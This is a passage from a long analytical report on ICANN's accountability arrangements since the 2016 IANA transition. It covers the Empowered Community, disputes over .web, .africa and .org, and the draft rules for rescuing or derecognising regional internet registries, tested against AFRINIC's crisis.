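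NTIA could have changed the contractor in a single decision. The slower process guards against careless changes of operator, which could disrupt the root zone, and discourages attempts to take control of the zone. But it can only remedy long-lasting failures, so ICANN's managers have much less reason to worry about it than they had to worry about the next tender.

### Parent, funder and customer

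ICANN appoints PTI's directors, pays its costs and is its client under the naming contract. If ICANN underfunded PTI and the service suffered, ICANN would be the party with the right to complain. ICANN's bylaws require it to enforce the contract, but a parent has little reason to act against a subsidiary whose budget it controls. ICANN's board also votes on whether PTI should lose the work.

Some critics wanted to take the root zone work away from ICANN, and in March 2014 the Internet Governance Project proposed moving it to a non-profit run by domain operators. Contract Co would have addressed the same concern by keeping a body outside ICANN in charge of the contract.

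The Coordination Group replied that a subsidiary kept the same team in the same role, so little could go wrong on the day of the transition. It also argued that making PTI a separate company ensured that ICANN's oversight was independent of the contractor, and that the customers' right to choose another operator was the main safeguard. The continuity argument is good, but the independence argument is much weaker, because ICANN elects PTI's directors and so isn't independent of it in any ordinary sense. The separate company does make a later split easier, since the staff, data and contract are already in one place.

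The decision not to create Contract Co has a better defence than the one the group gave. Contract Co would have had few staff and one valuable asset, the right to decide who ran the root zone. It would have needed its own board, elections and defence fund, and AFRINIC's history suggests how an interested party might have attacked it. The domain operators probably chose the smaller risk. But because no outside body could now dismiss ICANN, they needed a way for ICANN's own participants to control its board.

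### The Empowered Community

They created the Empowered Community, a California non-profit association that exists only to exercise certain powers over ICANN. It has no staff, property or directors. It has five participants, each with one vote:

- The Address Supporting Organization (ASO), through which the regional internet registries take part.
- The ccNSO, for country domains.
- The GNSO, for generic domains.
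- The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for individual internet users.
- The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), for governments.

The community formally appoints 15 of ICANN's 16 voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight, the ASO, ccNSO and GNSO pick two each, and the At-Large users pick one. The sixteenth is ICANN's president. Governments nominate none of the directors, and no government official may serve as one.

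An earlier draft, in August 2015, would have made the community ICANN's sole member. Members of a California non-profit have strong legal rights, including a vote on dissolving it. ICANN's board objected, and the final version made the community a "designator", which has the right to appoint and remove directors and any other rights the bylaws grant. AFRINIC's experience supports the board's objection, since Cloud Innovation relied on company law rights that AFRINIC's founders probably never expected a customer to use.

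The bylaws set a different threshold for different powers:

| Power | Participants who must support it | Most who may object |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget, operating plan or strategic plan | 4 | 1 |
| Reject a major change to PTI or a decision on separation | 4 | 1 |
| Recall the whole board except the president | 4 | 1 |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw amendment | 3 | 1 |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw or the articles of incorporation, or a sale of ICANN's assets | 3 | 1 |
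| Remove a director from the nominating committee's eight seats | 3 | 1 |
| Start an independent review of a board decision | 3 | 1 |
| Remove a director whom the ASO, ccNSO, GNSO or At-Large users nominated | Three-quarters majority within the group that nominated the director | None set |

If the community rejects a budget, ICANN operates on a caretaker budget until the dispute ends. AFRINIC had no such fallback when it could not approve its 2023 budget.

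Keith Drazek, a Verisign executive who helped design the system, defended it in *ICANN's Accountability & Transparency*, an article written with six co-authors, including Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project. The article describes the threshold for challenging the board as relatively low, at 60% of participants. That is right for an independent review or an ordinary bylaw amendment, but rejecting a budget or recalling the board takes 80%.

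Under the bylaws, the GAC cannot vote on a challenge to a board action that was based on the GAC's own consensus advice. A power that normally needs four supporters then needs only three of the four remaining participants. Without this rule, governments could press the board to adopt a measure and then help block a challenge to it. Several governments resented the rule and filed a minority statement, but the GAC as a whole did not object to sending the plan to the board.

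### A recall, step by step

Suppose an internet user thinks the board has badly misused ICANN's reserves and petitions the ALAC to recall it. The ALAC has 21 days to accept the petition. It then has 7 days to find two other participants that support the petition, or the process ends. If it finds them, a public forum follows, lasting up to 21 days and including at least one in-person meeting. All five participants then have another 21 days to state their positions. The process would take up to 70 days, or longer if the petitioners wait to hold the forum at ICANN's next public meeting.

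| Support | Object | Abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | The board goes |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | The board goes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | The board stays |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | The board stays |

A recall needs the support of four of the five participants, which leaves only one that could object, so the limit of one objection matters only for the powers that need three supporters. A participant that misses the deadline counts as abstaining, so any two can block a recall by doing nothing. The ASO and the GAC might well both stay out of a quarrel about domain names, the ASO because the registries care mainly about addresses and the GAC because governments often struggle to reach a consensus. The board would then survive even if the country domains, the generic domains and the users all wanted to remove it.

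If the recall passed, the 15 directors would lose their seats at once. Before taking office, each director must sign a conditional resignation that takes effect when the community gives notice of removal. If the board refuses to leave, the community can go to court, and ICANN has promised not to argue that the community's association lacks legal personhood.

ICANN directors whose terms expire stay in office until a successor is ready, so blocking the next round of appointments would not empty the board the way blocked elections emptied AFRINIC's.

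### The stress tests

The group that wrote these rules, CCWG-Accountability, tested them on paper against imagined disasters. According to its planning page, *ST-WP*, the group merged 25 contingencies from public comments into five categories. For each scenario, it compared what the community could do under the old rules and under the proposed ones, and judged whether that was enough. Because the group was judging its own rules, its approval is only modest evidence that they would work.

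CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 15* (2016), the final set of tests, began with insolvency. Its insolvency scenarios included a slump in the domain industry, a general financial crisis, expensive litigation and a major fraud. The group expected ICANN to survive a short crisis on its reserves and thought that the power to reject budgets would help. It conceded that both might be inadequate if losses were extreme and sustained.

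It was more confident about capture. In one scenario, one or several groups of stakeholders took control of ICANN. It judged the old rules inadequate for this and the new ones adequate, because other parties could challenge and block what a captured group had persuaded ICANN to do. This is plausible for one captured group, which has one vote in five. Someone who captured two groups could not take over the board but could protect it from recall.

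Stress Test 18 covered the possibility that ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) would switch from consensus to majority voting. The board had to look for a mutually acceptable solution before it could reject GAC advice, so a bloc of governments could have imposed that duty on ICANN over the objections of the rest. CCWG-Accountability's *Stress Tests* proposed that only consensus advice should create the duty, and the final bylaws adopted this. The GAC can still vote by majority, but the resulting advice does not create the duty.

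In the test closest to what later happened at AFRINIC, stakeholders use complaints and appeals so heavily that ICANN can no longer take decisions. The group judged the existing safeguards adequate but admitted that easier access to reviews could help a single party block action. In its test on new laws and regulations, it also recognised that the community was very unlikely to be able to make ICANN defy a court. The community's powers apply to the board, so they offer little protection against a litigant with an injunction.

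One test led to a rule that ties ICANN to California, to stop a future board from moving abroad to escape legal claims. Changing the articles of incorporation requires approval from three-quarters of the directors and written approval from the community. ICANN therefore remains subject to the courts that can enforce the community's powers, but also to American sanctions law and to lawsuits there by anyone else.

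### Opposition in Congress and the states' lawsuit

The plan took longer than NTIA had expected, so the agency extended ICANN's contract by a year, to 30 September 2016, with options for up to three more years, according to Next TV's *NTIA Hopes to Vet Domain Name Hand-Off by June*. Some critics still thought the work was rushed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objected in its *Comment on the CCWG-Accountability Draft Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* that the community was approving the reforms before anyone had drafted the bylaws.

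ICANN published its draft bylaws in April 2016, took comments for a month, and adopted them on 27 May. NTIA (2016) announced on 9 June that the transition plan met its criteria. The plan's supporters included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and the US Chamber of Commerce, according to CIO's *US agency lines up broad support for ICANN transition*.

Congress had more leverage than the think tanks. The House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2015 to secure congressional oversight of any transition, but it never became law. Congress also barred NTIA, in its spending bills, from using public money to give up its role. When NTIA confirmed in August 2016 that it would let the contract expire, the policy group TechFreedom called this a direct violation of the ban (CircleID, *NTIA to Allow IANA Functions Contract to Expire October 1*, 2016). NTIA maintained that it could use its funds to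 review the plan and prepare for the change. The ban would lapse on 30 September, the same day as the contract.

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, led an attempt to renew the ban through the bill funding the government from October. He argued that the transition would let authoritarian governments censor the internet. That argument was hard to reconcile with the design, which excludes government officials from ICANN's board and gives governments one of the community's five votes. Congress passed the funding bill on 28 September without the ban.

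The attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued in federal court in Texas that same day. They argued that NTIA was giving away government property without Congress's consent, that ICANN could interfere with free speech, and that it might tamper with .gov, the domain states use for their websites. On the property argument, the Benton Institute's *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight of Key Internet* records that a legal opinion from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had already found it unlikely that the domain name system or the root zone file was US government property. NTIA had also obtained ICANN's written assurance that it would not change .gov without the US government's approval.

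After a hearing on 30 September, Judge George Hanks refused to stop the transition, and the contract expired at midnight. If he had stopped it even temporarily, NTIA would probably have had to use its options to extend the contract. The transition would then have waited for the lawsuit, as AFRINIC's election later did.

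## ICANN's record since the transition: lawsuits, a blocked sale and delays

The end of the US contract changed little for the networks that use IANA's registers. On the fifth anniversary, ICANN (2021) wrote that the Customer Standing Committee had met every deliverable and that the regional registries and the IETF were satisfied with the service. This was ICANN's assessment of its own work, but its customers' reviews broadly agree. In March 2026 the committee that checks IANA's work on address blocks reported that IANA had met nearly all its targets in 2025, according to CADE's *Review finds IANA numbering services met performance targets in 2025* (2026). The exception was reverse DNS, the service that finds a domain name from an address, which met its target 80% of the time. The committee invited public comments on its review and received none.

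Teams of customers and other participants have reviewed PTI's work on domain names twice, and PTI kept the work both times. The first review began in September 2018. The second team made four recommendations. ICANN gave all four its highest priority and has started work on them, according to its *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*.

Since the transition, ICANN has twice changed the cryptographic key at the top of the domain name system. Computers use this key to check that answers from the root zone are genuine, so a computer without the new key may reject genuine answers. ICANN postponed the first change from 11 October 2017 to 11 October 2018 after measurements suggested that some networks were not ready. It made the second on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays ICANN's announcement that the change went to plan,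 though ICANN was still assessing reports of some affected systems.

Auditors have also found no exceptions in the management of this key for sixteen audits in a row (IANA, 2026). If the audits are annual, the run began around 2010, well before the transition. The clean record is therefore mostly evidence that a competent team stayed in place, which was the argument for creating PTI, and much weaker evidence that the new oversight works.

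### The Empowered Community's veto

The Empowered Community approves changes to ICANN's fundamental bylaws, but by 2022 none of its five participants had petitioned to use its powers against the board. Drazek and colleagues count this as a success. They argue that directors know the powers exist and avoid decisions that would provoke a challenge. But the powers would also go unused if they were too cumbersome.

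A dispute in 2024 gives better evidence of deterrence. ICANN had more than $200 million from auctions of new domains for grants, and the community agreed that none of it should be spent on appeals by rejected applicants. The board proposed a broader amendment that would have made it easier to exempt other programmes from appeals. Only the At-Large users supported it. The trade news site Domain Incite reported that the director Becky Burr told the GNSO's council that the text was "not going to pass the Empowered Community". ICANN replaced the amendment with an exemption for the grants alone.

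The veto worked there because the board needed the community's approval. Challenging a decision the board has already taken is much harder. A group of trademark lawyers within the GNSO had tried to contest ICANN's handling of the grants, but a board committee dismissed its request because the group had not shown that it was harmed. The group had asked others to join, but none could afford to. The council discussed having the whole community bring a case, which ICANN would have to pay for. The community had never done so, and Domain Incite thought the conditions were far from met.

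### Creditors and Iran's domain

Two months before the transition, an American appeals court stopped an attempt to take countries' domains from ICANN. Victims of terrorist attacks and their families had won large judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea, which those states did not pay. In June 2014 they served writs of attachment on ICANN, claiming the countries' domains (.ir, .sy and .kp) and IP addresses. A trial judge quashed the writs that November, ruling that local law did not treat a country's domain as property that a creditor could attach.

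The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the result for a different reason on 2 August 2016, in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*. It assumed that creditors might be able to attach a domain, but relied on a clause in the law on suits against foreign states that lets a court protect the interests of people who are not liable for the debt.

The judges found many such third-party interests. ICANN would have had to hand .ir to an operator it had not vetted, and people and businesses with .ir names depended on whoever ran the domain. Other networks follow ICANN's root zone only by choice, so a forced transfer might have led some to set up a rival one. The court refused to force the transfer because the creditors could not collect without harming these third parties. The case had taken just over two years.

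The US government still held the IANA contract and supported ICANN in the case, but the court's reasoning did not depend on the contract and should still hold now that it has ended. The ruling contrasts with the 2021 freeze on AFRINIC's accounts, which a Mauritian judge granted after hearing only from Cloud Innovation. But *Weinstein* protects entries in the register and does not protect the organisation that keeps it. The clause concerns the debts of foreign states, so it would not stop ICANN's own creditors from pursuing its bank accounts.

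ICANN later faced a similar demand from a government when Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's country domains after the Russian invasion of February 2022. ICANN refused on 2 March, replying that it had no authority to impose sanctions. It could refuse Ukraine's request by letter, but it could not refuse an American court order or sanctions law in the same way. Drazek and colleagues accept that the effect of American sanctions on ICANN still needs work.

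### The .africa dispute

Companies that applied to run new top-level domains in 2012 had to give up their right to sue ICANN over its decisions on their applications. They could use ICANN's Independent Review Process instead. According to ICANN (2023), a party harmed by an ICANN decision can ask an independent panel of three arbitrators whether the decision broke ICANN's articles or bylaws.

Two organisations applied for .africa: ZA Central Registry, a South African non-profit supported by the African Union, and DotConnectAfrica, a trust registered in Mauritius. In 2013 ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee advised against the trust's application, and ICANN stopped processing it. The trust asked for a review that October. In July 2015 the review panel ruled that ICANN had broken its own rules by accepting the governments' advice without looking into it properly. The panel recommended that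 ICANN resume evaluating the application and made ICANN pay the costs of the case.

The trust had won only a second evaluation of its bid for the domain. It sued ICANN in California in January 2016 and failed the evaluation the next month because it lacked the support of enough African governments. In April a federal judge temporarily barred ICANN from assigning .africa to anyone. The case later moved to a state court, which declined to keep the domain on hold. In February 2017 .africa entered the root zone under ZA Central Registry.

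No court tried the trust's allegations. During the review, its lawyers had argued that the panel's ruling should bind ICANN because the trust could not sue. The panel agreed. In 2019 the state court applied a principle called judicial estoppel and held that the trust could not win on that argument and then take the opposite position by suing. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021, eight years after the trust requested the review.

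Sophia Bekele, the trust's founder, argues in a CircleID article that its lawyers told the truth when they said it had no other forum. She also alleges that ICANN's staff behaved improperly. Her objection to the estoppel ruling has some force, because ICANN had written the waiver that made the panel the trust's only option. But the trust did get the evaluation that the panel recommended, and the waiver would have been a serious obstacle to its lawsuit even without that ruling.

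The same article describes another case, over .persiangulf, in which the claimant had legally ceased to exist in Bahrain in 2018. The case ended only in January 2026. The Mauritian courts dismissed several AFRINIC applications because they doubted someone's authority to act, whereas it apparently took years for anyone in ICANN's process to notice that a party no longer existed.

### Ten years over .web

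The .web dispute was the first test of the review process after the transition strengthened it. Seven companies wanted the domain, and six preferred a private auction, in which the losers would have shared the winning bid. The seventh, Nu Dot Co, insisted on an auction run by ICANN, in which the money goes to ICANN. Its refusal looked odd because one rival had promised it at least $17 million if it lost a private auction, according to Domain Name Wire (2026).

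Nu Dot Co won the .web auction in July 2016 at a price of $135 million, set by the second-highest bid, which came from Afilias. Verisign, which ran .web's most obvious competitor, .com, then disclosed that it had supplied the money in return for the .web contract.

A subsidiary of Donuts, another losing bidder, sued in federal court, and the judge dismissed the case because of the waiver. Afilias complained to ICANN that Nu Dot Co had hidden its backer and broken the auction rules. ICANN's directors discussed the complaints in private in November 2016 and informally agreed not to rule on them while related proceedings were pending, but did not tell Afilias. In June 2018 ICANN's staff nevertheless sent Nu Dot Co a contract, which the company signed and returned. The contract needed only ICANN's signature when Afilias began the procedure that leads to a review.

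| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July 2016 | Nu Dot Co wins the auction |
| November 2018 | Afilias asks for an independent review |
| 20 May 2021 | The panel rules against ICANN |
| 21 December 2021 | The panel rejects Afilias's challenge to the ruling, which becomes final |
| 30 April 2023 | ICANN's board finds that Nu Dot Co broke no rules |
| 14 July 2023 | Altanovo, as Afilias's applicant company is now called, asks for a second review |
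| February 2025 | The parties are still arguing over how Verisign and Nu Dot Co may take part |
| 22 July 2026 | Verisign announces that .web is in the root zone |

The panel named Afilias the prevailing party. ICANN's *Consideration of Final Declaration in the Afilias Domains No. 3 Limited* (2022) sets out the board's two main failures. The board had let the staff move towards a contract without anyone deciding whether the deal with Verisign was allowed, and it had not told Afilias that it was putting off the question. But the panel refused Afilias's requests to disqualify Nu Dot Co and order ICANN to negotiate with Afilias for the domain, because it thought that ICANN, with its expertise, should decide first.

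This division of work was defensible, since arbitrators know less than ICANN about its auction rules. But it sent the question back to the body that had avoided it for more than four years. The board took another 16 months after the ruling became final to clear Nu Dot Co. Altanovo began a new challenge within a day, according to a CircleID (2023) article that takes Verisign's side.

Domain Incite's *web ruling hands Afilias a chance, Verisign a problem* reports that the first review cost $1,198,493, all of which ICANN had to pay. The panel also ordered ICANN to pay $450,000 towards Afilias's legal fees over an earlier emergency request. Afilias later had to pay ICANN $236,884 for what the panel called a "frivolous" challenge to the ruling. This left ICANN about $1.4 million out of pocket, not counting the rest of its own lawyers' fees. Afilias's law firm, Dechert, described the case as a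 multimillion arbitration, so the fees were probably larger.

ICANN's board said it could pay the reimbursements to Afilias, about $929,000, from its existing budget. AFRINIC's legal bill in 2021 was smaller than that but far exceeded the amount it had budgeted.

The second review apparently never produced a ruling. Verisign (2026) says only that the parties resolved their disputes on confidential terms. Murphy (2026), in *web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, infers that Verisign paid Altanovo to withdraw, and Domain Name Wire also suspects a payment. If they are right, ten years of proceedings ended in the kind of private payment to a losing bidder that Nu Dot Co turned down in 2016. The public will be able to register .web names from 6 April 2027, according to Domain Brief's *web ist ab dem 6. April 2027 frei registrierbar* (2026).

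Cloud Innovation could keep leasing out its addresses during its lawsuits, but neither Verisign nor Altanovo could sell .web names during their dispute, so both eventually had something to gain from a settlement. Verisign was in less of a hurry because it kept selling .com names without competition from .web.

### Winning a review without getting a remedy

Bekele asks future applicants to consider what they could win if they proved ICANN wrong. She argues that "accountability without remedy is not accountability". The experience of Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, supports her argument more than the .africa case does.

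In 2019 ICANN removed the 10% annual limit on price rises for .org and .info. Namecheap asked for a review in February 2020, and in December 2022 the panel found that ICANN had breached its bylaws and acted too secretively. It recommended that ICANN commission an economic study and reconsider the limits. Little had happened by early 2024, so Namecheap sued in Los Angeles. In February 2025 the court confirmed that the panel's findings were valid. ICANN had meanwhile obtained the study and decided against restoring the limits. That summer the court refused to order ICANN to negotiate with the registries over prices, because ICANN had considered the panel's recommendations and there was nothing left to enforce.

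Namecheap then dropped a second review, as its lawyer confirmed in Petillion (2025). After nearly six years, it had proved a breach of ICANN's bylaws but had not changed any price. By February 2026 the .info registry had raised its yearly fee from $10.84 to $19, while the non-profit that runs .org had not raised its price.

A review panel that can only send a decision back to the board is less open to capture, because nobody can gain control of a domain by winning over three arbitrators. But a determined board can then make the same decision again with better paperwork. Courts have not provided a further check, because they have treated the review process as a reason not to intervene.

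The review process could be faster. ICANN's bylaws called for a standing panel of trained arbitrators for over a decade before ICANN named its 12 members in September 2024. By then claimants had filed more than 20 reviews in 16 years, and the parties to each had to find arbitrators from scratch. Burr thinks the bylaws invite overuse, since even an engineering firm that lost a bid for ICANN's business could demand a review.

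### The attempted sale of .org

Lifting the .org price limits also made the domain more attractive to investors. On 13 November 2019 the Internet Society, the non-profit that created the Public Interest Registry to run .org, announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities and other non-profits use .org heavily, and many objected that a for-profit owner would raise prices or give in more readily to censorship demands. The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control.

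ICANN is a charity under Californian law, so the state's attorney general can investigate it and take it to court if its directors neglect its public purpose. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, asked ICANN for documents in January 2020. On 15 April he urged it to reject the sale, citing doubts about Ethos's plans and finances, and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary. ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April, partly because the registry would take on $360 million of debt, and the sale failed after five and a half months without a lawsuit.

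Drazek and colleagues give the Empowered Community part of the credit for stopping the sale, arguing that the prospect of a challenge "cast a long shadow over board deliberations", but they offer no evidence of this from the directors. They also report that ICANN's legal staff had recommended the transfer and that the board chose to "concede" when the attorney general intervened. No participant in the community had petitioned to stop it. The attorney general's letter, which came two weeks before the decision, is a better explanation, although public opposition probably also mattered.

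A state official therefore did part of the job that NTIA had given up. The transition's designers had not planned for a state official to protect .org, but they had tied ICANN to California, which kept it under the attorney general's jurisdiction. This worried some people in ICANN's community. Californians elect their attorney general, and a company or campaign that loses the argument inside ICANN could lobby that office instead.

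Mauritius tried something similar with AFRINIC in July 2025, but its inspector lasted less than four weeks. Becerra had the advantage of using powers that already covered every charity in the state, so he did not need a special designation or a serving judge. He also acted before the sale went through, when ICANN only had to refuse it.

### Why ICANN has not had AFRINIC's experience

Drazek and colleagues judge, largely from three case studies, that the new arrangements work as intended. The studies cover the first key change, the .org sale and the European Union's 2018 privacy law. The law conflicted with ICANN's requirement that domain sellers publish their customers' contact details. ICANN's board adopted temporary rules that let sellers comply with the law, and the GNSO spent years working out permanent ones. The case studies leave out .web, in which Drazek's employer, Verisign, had $135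 million at stake.

Their judgement is fair but limited. Since 2016 ICANN has kept its root zone working, its money available and its board in place, while AFRINIC managed only to keep its register working. But none of ICANN's opponents wanted to stop it from functioning. Verisign and Altanovo both wanted ICANN to sign a contract with them, and Namecheap's business depends on the domain name system. Cloud Innovation, by contrast, benefited whenever AFRINIC could not act. The nearest equivalent at ICANN would be a rich registry operator about to lose its contract, and ICANN has not had to fight one for control of its board.

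Such an opponent would find ICANN harder to attack than AFRINIC, because the opponent would have no vote on liquidation and a court order blocking new appointments would leave the old directors in office. But the waiver that stopped Donuts covers only applicants for new domains, and Namecheap was able to take ICANN to court. The federal order over .africa also shows that a California judge will sometimes stop ICANN from acting before hearing the full case. That order affected only one domain, and ICANN has never had to operate under an order that froze its accounts or its board.

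The safeguards also need people to maintain them, and at least one seems to have lapsed. In 2016 ICANN transferred the IANA trademarks and the iana.org domain to the IETF Trust, as the registries had suggested. A Community Coordination Group was meant to supervise the trust on behalf of IANA's customers, but it never met, according to *IANA Intellectual Property*, a personal submission to ICANN (Crépin-Leblond, 2026).

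Crépin-Leblond writes that the trust appears to have transferred the trademarks and domain to a new corporation without the group's permission, although the 2016 agreement required it. The corporation then licensed them back to the trust, and the same person apparently signed for both sides. Replacement agreements that circulated in February 2026 leave the group out. He presents these points as grounds for an investigation, not as legal findings. If he is right, customers who wanted to replace PTI might first have to establish who owns IANA's name.

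## New rules for a registry that fails

When AFRINIC lost its board, ICANN and the other regional registries had no agreed procedure for suspending, rescuing or replacing the registry, or for running its services. The policy on regional registries, ICP-2, dates from 4 June 2001 and sets ten criteria for recognising a new registry, among them coverage of a whole continent, support from the region's network operators and a sustainable non-profit budget. ICANN could recognise AFRINIC in 2005, but according to Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert*, ICP-2 contains no procedure for withdrawing recognition.

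In October 2023, the month after a Mauritian court put AFRINIC into receivership, the NRO's executive council asked for a stronger ICP-2. The NRO's Number Council, which also serves as ICANN's Address Council, took on the work. According to ICANN's *Address Supporting Organization Information Session* (2026), one aim of the revision was to provide for derecognition, the withdrawal of a registry's official status.

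The Number Council first consulted on general principles. It then published full drafts in April and August 2025 and took comments on each, according to a chronology from the ASO (2026). The drafters agreed on a third version at a workshop in Seville in June 2026 and delivered it to the executive council in July. The NRO published it on 1 September in its *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps*. By then AFRINIC had had a new board for almost a year.

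The draft still needs the approval of ICANN's board and the registries. ASO's *Draft Timeline Q4 2025* scheduled the approval process to start in November 2026, but ARIN's *ASO AC Delivers Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document to NRO EC* (2026) said in July that a new timeline would follow. ICANN and the registries had apparently not adopted the draft by early December.

### Audits, reviews and rehabilitation

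The recommended text, the NRO's *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries*, lists 18 requirements that a registry must meet continually. For instance, a registry must be financially stable, and its board must keep effective control of it. Members must elect most of the board, and no person or group of linked companies may be able to control the registry.

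ICANN, or a firm it hires, would audit each registry against the whole list of requirements at least every five years. Between audits, a narrower compliance review could check specific requirements. ICANN could open a review if it reasonably believed that a registry was in breach. The registry, a majority of the other registries, or a group of the registry's members could also request one. The group would have to include 15% of the members or 1,000, whichever is fewer, and at least one must already have tried the registry's own procedures. ICANN would then decide whether the problem was serious enough to justify a review.

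To stop anyone from paralysing a registry with endless reviews, the drafters limited each party to two reviews of the same registry between audits and barred everyone from reopening an issue within a year of its resolution. These limits would not have affected any of Cloud Innovation's court applications.

If ICANN finds a breach, it can draw up a rehabilitation plan with the registries, setting out what the registry must fix and by when. ICANN then checks the results and publishes a report.

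### Emergency operation and derecognition

If a registry could not adequately provide some or all of its services, another organisation could take them over as a "Temporary Emergency Operator". The troubled registry could start this arrangement itself. Otherwise, ICANN and two-thirds of the other registries would have to agree, which with five registries means three of the other four. The arrangement would last up to 90 days, but the same parties could renew it, and the draft sets no limit on renewals. To make a handover possible, each registry would have to regularly share its records and systems with an emergency operator, under suitable data protection.

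Derecognition would be slower:

1. Any registry, ICANN, or a quarter of the registry's members (or 2,000 members, if that is fewer) submits a proposal naming the requirements the registry has failed to meet.
2. The registry responds.
3. Each of the other registries sends ICANN an assessment and declares any interest it has in the outcome.
4. ICANN reviews the assessments and may ask a registry to reconsider. If the troubled registry has not yet had a fair chance to fix the problem, it gets a rehabilitation plan, and the assessments begin again after the plan's deadline.
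5. ICANN decides. It can approve the proposal only if at least two-thirds of the other registries support it, so again three of four.
6. ICANN and the registries publish a transition plan, and the registry must hand its services to the successor that they name.

ICANN can refuse a proposal to derecognise a registry even if the other four registries all support it, but it cannot derecognise a registry if two of those four object. Sending no assessment has the same effect as objecting, because the threshold counts all four. If AFRINIC still had no board and another registry were in trouble, the remaining three would all have to agree.

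Nobody could amend the rules while an emergency arrangement was running or a derecognition proposal was pending. At other times, ICANN and every registry would have to agree to an amendment.

### What changed from the second draft

The drafters explain their revisions in NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 3* (2026).

| Subject | Second draft, August 2025 | Recommended draft, 2026 | Drafters' reason |
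|---|---|---|---|
| Regular audits | Every three years | Every five years | Registries might have been under audit continuously |
| Members' right to demand a check | 25% or 2,000 members, for an extra audit | 15% or 1,000 members, for a narrower review | To find problems early |
| Starting emergency operation | Unanimity | ICANN and two-thirds of the other registries, or the affected registry alone | To respond faster, for example after a natural disaster |
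| Recognising a new registry | All registries but one | Two-thirds of registries | Several registries might have a conflict of interest, or one might be unable to respond |
| Amendments during a crisis | No ban | Banned | To prevent hasty changes or weaker requirements |

The drafters kept the 90-day limit so that emergency operation would not become normal. Since renewals are not capped, the limit mainly requires ICANN and the other registries to decide again every three months and publish their reasons.

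The ban on amendments has a drawback that the drafters do not discuss. People are most likely to find faults in the rules during a long emergency, but they could not correct them until it ended. The rules also limit compliance reviews but set no similar limit on derecognition proposals. A single registry could therefore block amendments by submitting one proposal after another, though it could also block them by refusing to agree.

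### The draft applied to AFRINIC

The draft would have given ICANN and the other registries grounds to act at several points in AFRINIC's crisis.

| Date | Event at AFRINIC | What the draft would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | A court freezes its accounts for 84 days | AFRINIC's board could have requested an emergency operator if services had failed |
| November 2022 | Only three directors remain | A compliance review, because the board no longer controlled the registry |
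| September 2023 | A court appoints a receiver | A rehabilitation plan, if AFRINIC did not already have one |
| November 2024 | It stops issuing addresses | An emergency operator, with the agreement of ICANN and three registries |
| June 2025 | One party claims powers of attorney from nearly half the members | A review of whether one party could control AFRINIC |

The theft of addresses came earlier. At least one five-yearly audit would have fallen between the last entry without a ticket, in 2013, and the discovery of the theft in 2019, and it might have caught the theft. But the draft requires only that a registry's services be accurate and secure, and doesn't say how auditors should test this. An audit that looked only at board minutes and accounts would have missed the theft.

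The clearest breach began in November 2022, when AFRINIC no longer had enough directors to make a valid decision. ICANN could have opened a review at once, without waiting for the other registries or AFRINIC's members. A request from the members would have needed the support of a little over 300 of them.

A rehabilitation plan would have been much less useful. The obvious remedy was an election, but the courts first forbade one and then set their own deadlines for it. ICANN would have had to decide whether AFRINIC had had a "reasonable" opportunity to recover while a court was supervising that recovery. Because the draft contains a presumption in favour of rehabilitation, a proposal to derecognise AFRINIC might never have been decided.

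The new rules also make little allowance for a registry that breaks them because of a court injunction. A hostile member could use the courts to put a registry in breach and then ask for its derecognition. The risk is fairly small, because that member would still need a quarter of the membership to propose derecognition, and three other registries and ICANN to approve it.

The emergency provisions would have worked better, but only from November 2024. Until then, AFRINIC's staff kept the registry running and issued addresses, so there was no failed service to take over. CircleID's *Continuity Is Not Legitimacy* describes the general problem that an internet institution can keep operating while it loses the legitimacy behind its authority. The draft deals with operational failure through emergency operation and with loss of legitimacy through reviews and derecognition, which take much longer.

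If AFRINIC's staff had stopped work during the 2021 freeze, a 90-day term would have covered the freeze with six days to spare. The halt in new addresses lasted about eight months and would have required two renewals. The board vacancy lasted nearly three years, the equivalent of twelve 90-day terms.

The registries' earlier arrangements relied on a troubled registry's own board to ask for help. The draft would fix this gap by letting ICANN and three registries bring in an operator when there was no board to ask. But the draft has no provision for paying the operator. Unless the rules of the registries' stability fund change, the operator might start work for a registry that could not request the money to support it.

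The draft also doesn't require registries to keep directors in office until successors replace them, which would be the simplest protection against what happened in 2022. It does require them to follow "generally accepted principles of good corporate governance", but AFRINIC could plausibly have said that its constitution did.

### Whether derecognition would bind a Mauritian court

The draft is an agreement between ICANN and the registries. It would not bind a court in Mauritius, and AFRINIC would remain a Mauritian company whatever ICANN decided. Because a registry must have its headquarters in its own region, any permanent successor would also be subject to the courts of a country there.

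ICANN and the other registries could act on what lies outside Mauritius. AFRINIC would lose its seat in the NRO, and IANA, which works in California, could list the successor in the top-level registers. Operators could then consult the successor's database. Anything inside Mauritius would be much harder to move:

- **Data.** A derecognised registry must help to transfer its services, but the 2023 court order forbade AFRINIC to relocate, merge or restructure. A receiver who complied with the transition plan might be in contempt of court. The emergency operator's copy of the records would therefore matter more than the duty to hand them over, provided that AFRINIC had kept the copy current.
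- **Staff.** Employees have contracts with AFRINIC, and the successor would have to persuade them to change jobs.
- **Money.** AFRINIC's reserves would stay with the company. If the court liquidated it, a liquidator would deal with them under Mauritian law.
- **Members' contracts.** AFRINIC is the other party to each Registration Service Agreement, so members would probably have to sign new contracts with the successor. Cloud Innovation could refuse, and argue that its court orders still protected its registration.

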